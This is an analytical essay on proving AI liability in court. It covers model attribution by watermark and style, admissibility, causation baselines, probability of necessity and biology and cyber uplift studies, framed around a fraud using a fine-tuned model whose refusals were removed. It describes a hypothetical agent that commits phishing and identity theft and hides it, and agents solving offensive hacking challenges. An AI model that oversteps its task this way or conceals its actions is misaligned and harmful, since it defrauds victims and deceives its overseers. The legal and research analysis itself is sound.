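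Naming the model is more difficult. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) tested software that identified which of five models had written each of a set of C programs. It was right about 95 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The software relied partly on explanatory comments in the code, and one classifier's accuracy fell from about 93 to 85 per cent when the researchers removed them. Such software can only choose from the models on its list, so it will misidentify any program that another model wrote.

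Desai and colleagues generated stories, news articles and opinion pieces with 34 models from 11 companies, then asked five leading models to name the source without giving them a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8 per cent of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for only 35 per cent of texts from the other eight companies. It named the exact model for 10.7 per cent of all texts, and for only one of the 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. This method may give a claimant good evidence of which company's model was used, but it will give almost none of which version.

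The mistakes follow a pattern that could get the wrong company sued. Fable 5.2 and two other strong models attributed at least 89 per cent of texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, open-weight models from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Zhipu, to Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused both companies of distillation, meaning training a model on another model's outputs, which can pass on the other model's style. Tamim and Khan note that distillation can sometimes pass on a watermark too.

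### Why a match is not yet proof

Suppose a detector flags 90 per cent of the texts that a certain model wrote and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other texts. The probability that the model wrote a flagged text still depends on how likely that was before anyone ran the detector.

If the other evidence leaves five equally likely candidates, the model wrote the text in 200 of 1,000 such cases, and the detector flags 180 of them. It also flags 8 of the other 800, so 180 of the 188 matches are correct, and a match makes it 96 per cent likely that the model wrote the text. If the other evidence instead gives the model only a 1 in 100 chance of having written the text, it wrote 10 of the 1,000 texts, and the detector flags 9 of them. It also flags about 10 of the other 990, so only 9 of roughly 19 matches are correct, or 48 per cent, and the claimant fails to show that the model more likely than not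 wrote the text.

The clinic can strengthen a match with ordinary evidence, such as a card payment to one AI company or a billing entry from the relevant afternoon. Neither proves much alone, but each reduces the number of plausible candidates. Without such evidence, the clinic may have to rely on the special rules for claimants who cannot identify one defendant.

The calculation also assumes that the detector makes mistakes at the same rate for every other source, which is far from true when it judges by style. Suppose the text came from either Claude or Kimi K3, each equally likely at the start, and the judging model attributes nearly every Claude text and 89 per cent of Kimi texts to Claude. An attribution to Claude then raises the probability that Claude wrote the text from 50 per cent to only about 53. An expert who quoted the 99.8 per cent figure in that case would badly mislead a jury.

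A defendant can make the opposite mistake of treating a missing watermark as proof of innocence. If a detector finds 39 per cent of watermarks in text of that length and wrongly flags 1 per cent of unmarked text, a negative result lowers the probability that the defendant's model wrote the letter only from 50 per cent to 38 per cent. *Watermarking* (2026) proposes a detector with separate limits for false attribution and false exclusion, which would let a court see the risk of each error.

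### Whether a court would admit the evidence

Federal judges in the United States screen scientific evidence before a jury hears it. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the side that calls an expert must show that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods that the expert applied reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed five factors for judging a method: whether others can test it, whether it has gone through peer review, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, and whether specialists generally accept it. Judges weigh these factors flexibly, and some states still rely mainly on general acceptance.

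Tamim and Khan conclude that all three of their watermarking schemes pass on testing and peer review, fail on error rate and standards, and partly satisfy general acceptance. They go too far in suggesting that the evidence would disappear if a defence lawyer paraphrased a marked text in front of the judge until the mark was gone. The original text would still carry the mark, and the demonstration would show only that detectors miss marks in edited copies. Their point about false positives, which are the real danger to a defendant, is stronger. Their SynthID-Text detector flagged 10 of 184 unmarked texts, including a standard typing-test sentence.

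That rate of 5.4 per cent partly reflects a fixed threshold. Nemecek and colleagues reset their threshold for each text length so that the detector flagged 1 per cent of unmarked passages. An expert who did the same with business letters could give the court a defensible error rate. The choice of detector also matters. *TextSeal* (2026) rejects SynthID-Text's trained detector because that detector does not guarantee a false-positive rate, and uses a z-score instead.

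Commercial watermarks are harder to check. Nemecek and colleagues found that no company has disclosed how it calibrates its detector, so outsiders cannot confirm the error rates. Each company also decides who may use its detector. OpenAI accepts applications from researchers and expert organisations, while Anthropic gives access to bodies such as regulators, law enforcement and the press. The clinic might persuade the police to run the test, or ask a court to order it, but if the chatbot's company is a defendant, it controls a test that could produce evidence against it.

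A proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, such as a printout from a detector. The federal rules committee received more than 70 written comments, and in June 2026 the body that oversees it sent the proposal back for revision and further study, according to the law firm Proskauer. LexVisio (2026) reported that the committee then planned a small conference with technical experts for 15 October. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), any version of the rule is more than three years from taking effect. The delay matters little to a claimant who calls an expert, because Rule 702 already covers the testimony. English civil courts have no *Daubert* test. A party needs the court's permission to use an expert, and the judge, who usually sits without a jury, decides how much weight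 the evidence deserves.

### What the EU's marking duty adds

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to put machine-readable marks on their output so that others can detect it as artificial. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems, and providers of older systems had until 2 December to comply (Lewis Silkin, 2026). The marks must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable as far as technically feasible.

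About 190 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. The law firm Freshfields says the code in practice calls for at least two layers of marking. For text in a file, these could be a watermark in the wording and signed metadata that records the file's origin. A forged invoice that arrives as an image might still contain the metadata, but taking a screenshot or converting the file can remove it, and a letter pasted into an email loses it.

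The duty is meant to show that text is artificial, and it gives the clinic limited help in finding out whose model wrote it. Nemecek and colleagues note that each provider uses its own scheme and keys, with no shared detector, so the clinic would have to approach the companies one by one. The Act also exempts systems to the extent that they assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter what the user supplied, which may well cover polishing the English in a letter.

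Tracing a text to a model doesn't show whether the text made any difference. Suppose the chatbot's company runs its detector and finds a strong mark in the covering letter, and an expert gives a sound error rate. The clinic can then prove that the chatbot reworded the letter. But the clerk may have paid because the invoices had the right prices and went to the right person, and might have paid just as readily if the English had been clumsy.

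## Whether the harm would have happened without the model

Even if the hosting firm's log proves that the altered model wrote the forged invoices, the clinic's lawyers must still show that the clinic would have kept its $400,000 if the model had not been used. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, observes that legal scholars writing about AI liability have largely avoided causation because it is hard to decide whether AI caused a given accident.

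### The but-for test and its baseline

The Restatement (Third) of Torts is a summary of the law written to guide courts by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. American courts often borrow its wording. Open Casebook's *Causation in Fact* reprints section 26, which makes the but-for test the ordinary rule for factual causation. Under this test, conduct is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the conduct, so the court has to imagine it and compare it with what did happen. This imagined world is the baseline, and choosing a different one can reverse the answer.

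*Causation in the Restatement (Third) of Torts* (Robertson, 2009) sets out how a court should construct the counterfactual. The court identifies the injury and the conduct that the claimant calls careless. It then imagines the defendant behaving just carefully enough to escape blame, with nothing else changed, and asks whether the injury would probably still have happened. If a speeding driver hits a pedestrian, the court imagines the same driver on the same road at a safe speed. It does not imagine the driver staying at home, because the law did not require that. If the driver could not have stopped in time even at a safe speed, the speeding did not cause the injury.

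This requirement, called tortious-aspect causation, defeats some claims that look strong. Robertson gives the example of a man who hurts himself by using a product dangerously and sues because it carried no warning. If he admits that he would not have read a warning, its absence made no difference to his injury, and the judge will probably rule against him without asking the jury.

### Three baselines for the clinic

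When the clinic's lawyers imagine the fraud without AI, they have no legal reason to remove web search too, because nobody in the chain was careless in letting the fraudster use it. Removing both would leave the fraudster with only a word processor and some old invoices, and that comparison would make the model look most important.

A second baseline keeps the web search and removes only the altered model. It fits a claim that the developer should never have published the weights, because on that claim a careful developer would have kept them private. The fraudster might still have used another company's model, which is a problem for the law on harms with more causes than were needed.

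The third keeps the model and adds the safeguard that the developer omitted. Suppose the clinic says that the developer could have trained the model to refuse fraudulent requests in a way that was harder to undo. Because the fine-tuner removed the original refusals, the lawyers must show that sturdier ones would have stopped or at least deterred the fine-tuner. If the fine-tuner could have removed the sturdier refusals with another week's work, the omission made no difference, however much the model helped the fraudster.

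The baseline therefore depends on what the clinic claims was careless. If it challenges the release itself, causation is easier to prove, but a jury may well think that publishing the weights was reasonable. If it challenges a missing safeguard, carelessness may be easier to prove, but causation is harder because a world with the safeguard differs much less from what actually happened.

It is harder still to show that a skipped safety test made a difference. The test would have had to reveal the weakness, the developer would have had to act on the result, and that action would have had to stop the fraud. If each step is 75 per cent likely given the ones before it, all three together are only 42 per cent likely.

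### Whether strict liability is the answer

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thinks this burden is a reason to change the law. Ramakrishnan reports his argument with an example in which a developer carelessly omits some safety testing and the model then gives a user advice that injures somebody. Weil argues that the advice may be difficult to connect to the missing test because nobody can trace it back through the model's inner workings. He would therefore hold developers strictly liable for harms that their models cause, so claimants would not have to isolate a careless act.

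Weil sees the main difficulty as finding a precaution that would have worked. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (Weil, 2024) argues that claimants will find it "extremely difficult" to identify a reasonable step that would have prevented the injury, and that declining to build the system does not count as one under current law. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) imagines a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it hides what it has done. The victims would have to prove that some specific precaution by the developer would have prevented this, and Weil doubts that they always could.

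Ramakrishnan replies that courts have dealt with the same difficulty for decades. Nobody can prove what an injured person would have done with a warning that was never given, so judges often let a jury presume that the person would have heeded it. Courts also tend to accept weaker proof when the ordinary rules would shut out a category of people with plausible claims and the defendant was clearly careless. Ramakrishnan also suspects, while admitting that this is speculative, that strict liability could backfire, because judges who see no evidence of carelessness might examine causation more closely and dismiss claims that a jury would otherwise have heard.

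Weil is right about the burden, but opacity does not explain much of it. An expert who cannot trace an answer through a model's parameters can still run the model many times with and without the safeguard and count the harmful answers. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce suggests that simulations with different inputs or guardrails may help to prove causation, although it accepts that the comparison will sometimes be impossible because nobody kept the evidence or can reconstruct what an autonomous system did. A simulation cannot show how the company would have reacted to a bad test result, but internal documents may settle that question, for instance if the company had delayed an earlier model after a similar result.

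Weil's argument is strongest where no precaution known at the time would have worked. Easier rules of proof should not help the claimant there, because ordinary care would not have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan's best response is that releasing a model with such a fault can itself be careless, in which case the comparison is with a world without the model. Weil doubts that courts would treat the release itself as careless, because they do not ask whether a driver's trip was worth its risks and would probably ask only whether an AI company had followed established safety practices.

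Ramakrishnan's examples show that courts can make proof easier, but they come mostly from cases about injury and disease, and it is unclear whether judges would do the same for a business that had lost money. Neither reform would help the clinic much. Under strict liability, it would still have to prove that the model made a difference to the fraud. A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped to design, SB 358, makes developers liable only where neither the user nor a firm that modified the model intended the wrong or could reasonably have foreseen it. The person who defrauded the clinic intended the fraud, so the bill would not make the developer liable.

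### Turning a trial into a probability

Whichever law applies, the clinic needs evidence about whether the same fraud would have happened without the model. An uplift study is the obvious source. In a hypothetical study, researchers randomly divide 300 people into three equal groups and ask each person to forge an invoice that a mock accounts department will pay. In the group with the altered model and web search, 12 of the 100 people succeed. In the group with web search alone, 8 succeed, and in the group with neither, 3 succeed.

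Such a trial is evidence of general causation, which Wagner (2024), in *Causal AI*, calls forward-looking. The court's question about the clinic, however, concerns a loss that has already happened. One way to quantify the answer is the probability of necessity, which is the probability that an outcome that occurred would not have occurred without the exposure, here the altered model.

Two assumptions are needed to estimate the chance that a harm would have happened anyway from success rates with and without the model. The first is that use of the model was effectively random, so that people who used it were no better or worse at forging invoices than those who did not. In a randomized trial, random assignment ensures this, apart from chance differences between the groups. Outside a trial, experienced criminals may be quicker to take up new tools, which would make the model look more useful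 than it is. The second assumption is that the model never prevents the harm, so that anybody who would succeed without it would also succeed with it.

On those assumptions the arithmetic is short. If 8 people in 100 would succeed with web search alone, they are also among the 12 who succeed with the model. The other 4 owe their success to it. Pick one of the 12 at random, and the probability that the model was necessary is 4 in 12, or one third. In general, if p₁ is the success rate with the model and p₀ the rate without it, the relative risk, RR, is p₁/p₀ and

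probability of necessity = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = 1 − 1/RR

The probability of necessity exceeds one half exactly when the relative risk exceeds 2. Compared with the group that had neither tool, the relative risk is 4 and the probability of necessity is three quarters. The choice of baseline therefore determines whether the same 12 successes are enough to win the case.

| Baseline | Successes per 100 | Relative risk of the real situation | Probability of necessity |
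|---|---|---|---|
| Neither AI nor web search | 3 | 4 | 75% |
| Web search alone | 8 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Web search and the same model with the missing safeguard | 10 | 1.2 | 17% |

The last row adds a hypothetical fourth group, whose model has a safeguard that users get around about half the time. Tortious-aspect causation requires this comparison when the claim concerns a missing safeguard, and it is the least favorable of the three to the clinic. Comparing with a model that always refused would not help the clinic much, because a refused user still has web search. Refusals could hardly push the success rate below 8, so the probability that omitting them caused the harm would be one third at most. A safeguard that closed the user's account and alerted the police might lower the rate further.

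A trial of this size would also give an imprecise estimate. With 12 successes against 8, the conventional 95 per cent interval for the relative risk runs from about 0.6 to 3.5, so the data are consistent with the model hindering forgers and with it more than tripling their success rate.

### When the model sometimes gets in the way

The assumption that a model never prevents the harm is doubtful. A model may name a bank that does not exist, or persuade a forger to use an elaborate method that fails instead of a crude one that would have worked.

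Without that assumption, the people who could succeed in the trial fall into three groups: those who would succeed only with the model, those who would succeed only without it, and those who would succeed either way. With the model, 12 in 100 people succeed, and with web search alone, 8 in 100 do. Both figures include the people who would succeed either way, but the trial cannot measure how many there are, because nobody can take the same test for the first time twice. If all 8 would succeed either way, the model was necessary for 4 of its 12 successes, as before. If none would, it was necessary for all 12, and it also caused 8 other people to fail who would have succeeded without it. The probability of necessity could therefore be anywhere from one third to 1.

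The computer scientists Jin Tian and Judea Pearl proved the general result in *Probabilities of Causation* (2000). When use is as good as random, and a trial supplies the only data, the probability of necessity lies between these limits:

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ probability of necessity ≤ (1 − p₀) / p₁

A lower limit below 0 counts as 0, and an upper limit above 1 counts as 1. The upper limit is informative only if success is common, and for anything as rare as a successful fraud it is always 1. If 90 per cent succeeded with the model and 40 per cent without it, the limits would be 56 and 67 per cent, and the trial alone would show that the model was probably necessary.

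The earlier formula gives the lower limit, so a relative risk above 2 puts the probability of necessity above one half even if the model sometimes hinders people. If the relative risk is below 2, the probability could be above or below one half. To pass one half on the figures for web search, the clinic would have to show that more than 2 in every 100 people fail with the model but would have succeeded without it. That is quite possible, but the clinic would need evidence, such as recordings of participants whom the model misled.

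Tian and Pearl also found that a second source of data can greatly narrow the range. In their invented example, a trial finds that 16 in 1,000 patients die with a drug and 14 in 1,000 die without it. Outside the trial, 1,000 patients choose the drug and 2 of them die, while 1,000 decline it and 28 die. At the trial's death rate without the drug, about 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if none had taken it. The people who declined it account for all 28 deaths, so neither of the two who died after taking it would have died without it. The probability of necessity is therefore 1, although the relative risk in the trial is only 1.14. The calculation requires the trial to have drawn on the same population, and it ignores chance. Repeating it for fraud would require data on how often criminals fail with and without a model, which would be hard to get because criminals seldom report their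 failures.

### The doubling-of-risk rule

Courts reached the same threshold of 2 in lawsuits about drugs and chemicals. The best-known decision came in 1995 in the *Daubert* case, after the Supreme Court's 1993 ruling on expert evidence sent it back to the federal appeals court for the western states. Two children had been born with limb defects after their mothers took Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. About one child in 1,000 has such a defect anyway, so the court required proof that the rate among children exposed to Bendectin was more than two in 1,000. The court reasoned that the drug was more likely than not the source of a particular child's injury only if the rate was that high. None of the experts on population studies claimed that Bendectin doubled the rate, and the court ruled for the manufacturer.

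The Texas Supreme Court reasoned similarly in another Bendectin case, *Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals v. Havner* (1997). England's High Court applied the threshold in *XYZ v Schering Health Care* (2002), where women who had blood clots after taking newer contraceptive pills lost because the judge put the relative risk at about 1.7. In a later UK Supreme Court case, *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), some judges were wary of letting statistics alone decide who caused a disease.

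The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins object that a ratio below 2 does not show that causation is improbable. A study that counts how many people fall ill records the extra cases but misses the effect on people who would have fallen ill anyway and did so sooner because of the exposure. If a chemical brings a cancer forward from the age of 70 to 50, it has harmed the patient, but a lifetime count records one case with or without the chemical. A chemical could in principle hasten most of the cancers in a group while raising the total only slightly. The formula 1 − 1/RR counts only the extra cases, so it can understate the share of cases in which the exposure played a part.

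Hastening a harm matters for AI too, because speed is one of the main advantages a model gives a criminal. Suppose the fraudster used the model to produce a convincing invoice in March, but could have produced one without it by September. The trial might record a success in both groups if it allowed enough time. Whether the model caused the loss then depends on how the court describes the injury. The model caused a payment in March, but if the clinic would have lost the same sum in September anyway, a court might award little more than interest. If the clinic had planned to start telephoning suppliers about unusual bills in June, the delay would have saved all the money.

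Defenders of the threshold can answer that the claimant has the burden of proof. Greenland and Robins show that the true probability may be higher than the formula gives, but a claimant who offers only a ratio of 1.5 has given the jury no reason to think that it is. This answer is good only when the ratio is the sole evidence. Even the court in the 1995 decision accepted, in a footnote, that a ratio below 2 could suffice in combination with other evidence, for example if a claimant could rule out a cause that the study did not separate from the others.

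The Restatement takes much the same position. Its comment on section 28, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Restatement (Third) of Torts on General v. Specific Causation*, would let a jury find that an exposure caused a particular person's disease if a sound study shows a ratio above 2. It also says that a fixed requirement of a doubling is usually inappropriate. Depending on the other evidence, a smaller increase may be enough and a larger one may fall short. This seems right. A doubling is a good reason to let a claimant continue, but its absence shouldn't stop a claimant who has other evidence.

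### What evidence about the user adds

A population figure describes an average participant, and the clinic's fraudster may have been very different. For disease cases, the Restatement comment asks whether the claimant had a dose similar to that of the people in the study, had more or less exposure to other possible causes, and resembled them in age, health and other traits. For the clinic, the equivalent factors are how heavily the fraudster relied on the model, which other tools were available, and how skilled the fraudster already was.

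The probability that the model was necessary can depend on the fraudster's skill. Suppose that 20 people in each group of 100 had forged documents before, and that 7 of the 20 succeed whether their group has the model or only web search. Of the 80 beginners in each group, 5 succeed with the model and 1 with only web search. The totals are still 12 and 8. If the model never causes someone to fail who would have succeeded without it, the probability that it was necessary is zero for an experienced forger who succeeded with it and four fifths for a beginner who did. An expert would want a far larger trial before relying on 5 successes against 1, but a claimant who can prove that the fraudster was a beginner should not have to accept the average of one third.

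Earlier failures are good evidence that a fraudster was a beginner. Suppose the police find ten invoices that the same person forged without AI, all of which failed. On the figures above, an experienced forger succeeds 35 per cent of the time with web search alone, and so would fail ten times in a row about 1.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 88 per cent for a beginner. The ten failures therefore make it very likely that the fraudster was a beginner, as long as the attempts were independent of one another. The hosting firm's lawyers would argue that they were not, because people learn from failure, and that the eleventh invoice might have worked without any model.

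Search records can help either side. If the fraudster had already found a genuine invoice from the supplier and copied its layout, the model contributed less. If the fraudster had spent weeks trying to find out how the supplier numbers its invoices, and the model then suggested a pattern that fooled the clinic, the records show what the fraudster lacked and that the model supplied it. The dates of the searches matter because a search made after the model's answer may only have been a check on it.

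The user's messages to the model are harder to interpret. A complaint that clerks kept spotting the forgeries is evidence that earlier attempts failed. A request to fix the grammar suggests that the rest was ready. A user who declares that nothing will stop them would be more likely to find another way without the model, which weakens the argument that the model was necessary. The clinic has a stronger case if the user hesitated until the model made the fraud look easy. People also lie to chatbots, often to get past a refusal, so a lawyer would want evidence from outside the conversation to support the user's claims.

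The best witness may be the clerk who paid, because the clerk knows whether the covering letter mattered. If the clerk sent back two clumsy forgeries that spring and paid the third because it looked right, a relative risk of 1.5 should not stop the clinic from getting its case to a jury.

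## What uplift studies say about a single case

The forgery trial with 300 people was hypothetical, but researchers have run many real experiments of the same kind. Some of the most prominent test whether AI models help people make biological weapons or break into computers. These experiments have little to do with invoices, but an expert testing the altered model for the clinic would use the same methods, and the defendants' lawyers would attack the same weaknesses.

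### How an uplift study works

An uplift study compares how well people do a task with an AI model and with other resources, usually web search. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public uplift study done in a biology laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 adults around Boston, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, and gave them tasks that stood in for the skills needed to make a virus.

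An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to a group with AI models and internet access, and the other 76 to a group with internet access alone. In a small study, random assignment can still leave one group more skilled than the other by chance. *Beyond Automation* (2026), a trial of 40 people in penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission), reduced this risk by pairing people of similar experience and randomly giving AI to one person in each pair.

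The control group's tools set the baseline. Hong and colleagues let their control group use search engines, online textbooks and videos, but blocked email, messaging and every known AI tool, including the AI summaries in search results. Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 experts with experience of such studies for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), and heard that some control groups get only basic search while others get human experts or other software. A court would need to know whether the control group had roughly what the fraudster would have had without the model.

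Researchers also define success in advance. In the laboratory trial, the main outcome was completing three core tasks within eight weeks, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The participants necessarily knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried.

Careful researchers publicly register their main outcome and planned analysis before they see the results. Otherwise they could measure twenty outcomes and report only the one that looked best. Hong and colleagues registered their trial before it started, and their analysis plan before they knew who had used AI. They lowered the pass mark for one task after the participants had finished but before learning who was in which group, and a lawyer cross-examining an expert would ask about that change.

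### Two studies that point different ways

In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The relative risk was 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. The AI group used the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3.

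The secondary results look better for AI. On the core task that most people completed, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the control group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one model and estimated that AI would make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than a registered outcome.

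The trial's results surprised specialists. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the results. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecast was that 12 per cent of the control group and 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks, a relative risk of 2.25, which satisfies the doubling rule. An expert witness relying on informed opinion in early 2025 might therefore have told a jury that the model was probably necessary, but the trial a few months later would not have supported that testimony.

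In the second study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners only written questions and computer tasks, drawn from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background did some tasks with AI and others without. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds typically did one task each, with or without AI. AI raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, and the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models again came from the first half of 2025.

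AI helped on seven of the eight test sets. On the eighth, the groups with and without AI did about equally well, and the researchers suspect this was because they had given everyone the key scientific paper at the start. If so, much of the model's usual contribution on that task was finding the right source.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Hong's participants had to do hands-on work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that people without training in biology more often lack skill than knowledge. Completing a chain of tasks is also harder than answering one question. A larger share of Hong's AI group than of the control group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, but this did not lead to more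 people finishing the whole sequence.

Forging an invoice is more like desk work than laboratory work, so Zhang's study is probably the better guide to the clinic's case. But the study measured whether answers were right, while the clinic's loss depended on whether a clerk believed a document.

### Results from the UK AI Security Institute and from Anthropic

The UK government's AI Security Institute reported a similar gain on written work in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. People without a scientific background had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan if they used leading AI models instead of the internet alone, with an interval from 2.8 to 7.9. The institute also found in its own laboratory studies that beginners with AI could succeed at hard practical tasks, but it gave no success rates.

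The institute commissioned a randomized trial on hacking from the research organisation RAND. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) tested 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Almost nobody completed the harder simulated attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. However, the differences in the trial were generally not statistically significant.

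A few months later, the same team gave the challenges to the coding agent Claude Code. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6, solved every challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers used simple prompts that required no real knowledge of hacking. But in the network from the *Beyond Automation* study, Claude Code running a DeepSeek model could not get into any internal machine without human help.

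Developers publish their own results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview included two biology uplift trials. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, people who planned a virology procedure with that model made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for people using the older Claude Opus 4.6. In a trial on catastrophic scenarios, the assessors found no plan that was both much improved by the AI's help and likely to succeed.

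The comparison with Opus 4.6 suggests how much the new model added for somebody who already had the old one. This baseline is useful if a claimant says a developer was careless to release the new model, because the old one would still have been available. The clinic could not use it to work out how the fraudster would have done with web search alone.

Anthropic's later conclusions are stronger. In June, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers in chemistry and biology. In September, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 concluded that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to design a new one. These are the company's overall judgements from several kinds of test, so a claimant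 cannot turn them into a relative risk. But they show how much more capable models have become since the two February studies, whose participants used models released more than a year earlier.

### Putting real figures into the formula

If the model never hinders anyone, the probability of necessity is 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk. If it sometimes does, the probability is at least that. The table applies this formula to the two February studies. For Zhang's study, it uses the approximate success rates of 5 and 17 per cent and converts the interval for the odds into one for the relative risk.

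| Result | Relative risk (95% interval) | Probability of necessity (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, all three core tasks | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 0% (0–62%) |
| Hong and colleagues, typical task, combined estimate | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) | 30% (0–62%) |
| Zhang and colleagues, written and computer tasks | about 3.4 (2.4–5.3) | about 71% (59–81%) |

Suppose a beginner used a mid-2025 model to make a virus, somebody fell ill, and the victim sued the developer with no evidence of causation except the laboratory trial. The best estimate of 30 per cent is well short of the civil standard. A rough calculation from the interval gives about a one in eight chance that the true ratio is above 2. A judge who followed the 1995 *Daubert* decision strictly would reject the claim, while one who followed the Restatement would ask what other evidence the victim had.

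The developer could not use the trial to prove that its model was harmless, either. Hong and colleagues calculated that they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Doubling the odds would raise the success rate from the control group's 6.6 per cent to about 12 per cent, a relative risk of nearly two. The trial would therefore probably have missed an effect nearly as large as the one courts look for. The main result supports only the conclusion that the effect on beginners was not enormous.

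Zhang's study gives a much higher figure, 71 per cent, and even the lower end of its interval is above 50 per cent. It could help the victim prove that models of this kind give beginners knowledge they would not have found on the internet. But the figure applies to correct answers, so for a completed harm the expert would also have to explain how a correct answer led to an illness.

Experts must also be careful not to treat an odds ratio as a relative risk. The odds of success are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, and an odds ratio is close to the relative risk only if success is rare. UK AISI's figure of 4.7 is an odds ratio. If 5 per cent of the internet group had written a workable plan, that figure would imply that about 20 per cent of the AI group did, for a relative risk of about 4. If 40 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, it would imply about 76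 per cent of the AI group did, for a relative risk of only 1.9. The same odds ratio could therefore correspond to a relative risk above or below the doubling rule's threshold of 2.

Differences in percentage points are just as ambiguous. The 18-point gain for novice hackers would give a probability of necessity of 64 per cent if their success rate rose from 10 to 28 per cent, but 23 per cent if it rose from 60 to 78. A claimant needs the success rates of both groups for an expert to calculate this probability.

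### Whether the person matches

Studies conflict on how to adjust an average ratio for a particular person's skill. Aguirre and colleagues saw signs that novices gained more than technical people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that earlier experience changed the effect, but they could test this on only one task. An expert who adjusted the average for a particular fraudster without a supporting study would be guessing.

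How much the fraudster used the model is weak evidence of how much it helped. If the hosting firm's log shows 400 prompts, the clinic will argue that the fraudster depended on the model. But heavier users in the laboratory trial were no more likely to succeed on the task that the researchers examined, while UK AISI reports that people who interacted more with the model in its studies did better. Participants chose how much to use the model, so neither result proves much about cause. People may ask more questions because they are struggling, or because they work harder at everything.

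Paskov and colleagues explain that studies of misuse have to rely on students or professionals, whose motives differ from those of real attackers. Most of Zhang's participants on the written tasks were staff who earned an hourly wage with no bonus for success. That gave the control group little reason to cheat by using AI, but also gave all participants less reason to persist than a criminal has. A determined fraudster may be more likely than a participant to succeed without the model, but may also get more out of it, so determination alone does not favour either side.

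Records of real misuse avoid this problem but have no control group. Anthropic rated how much its models had helped people it found using them for cyber operations, and the share it classed as medium risk or higher rose from 33 to 56 per cent between the first and second halves of the year it studied. This is good evidence that attackers are using AI for more serious work, but it doesn't show how many of the attacks would have happened anyway.

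### Whether the model and its safeguards match

A large trial can take more than a year to prepare and run, and models change much faster. A co-author of the laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), counted four major model launches during the trial. Providers also sometimes change a model without telling the researchers. One of Paskov's interviewees noticed that the same model was refusing many more requests than it had when the team was designing its experiment.

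The RAND results show how much the date can matter. The randomized trial is roughly the right evidence if a novice broke into a company's network with a chatbot's help in October 2025, but it would badly understate an agent's contribution to a novice's break-in in June 2026. The later test would overstate the chatbot's contribution to the 2025 break-in. An expert should test the model version named in the log, if it still exists, with the tools the attacker had.

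Control groups also go out of date. Hong and Zhang both kept AI search summaries from their control groups, which made the comparison cleaner. But by 2026 a fraudster who never used a chatbot might still get AI-written answers from an ordinary search engine. A control group without those answers would then do worse than the fraudster would have done without the altered model, so the study would exaggerate what the model added.

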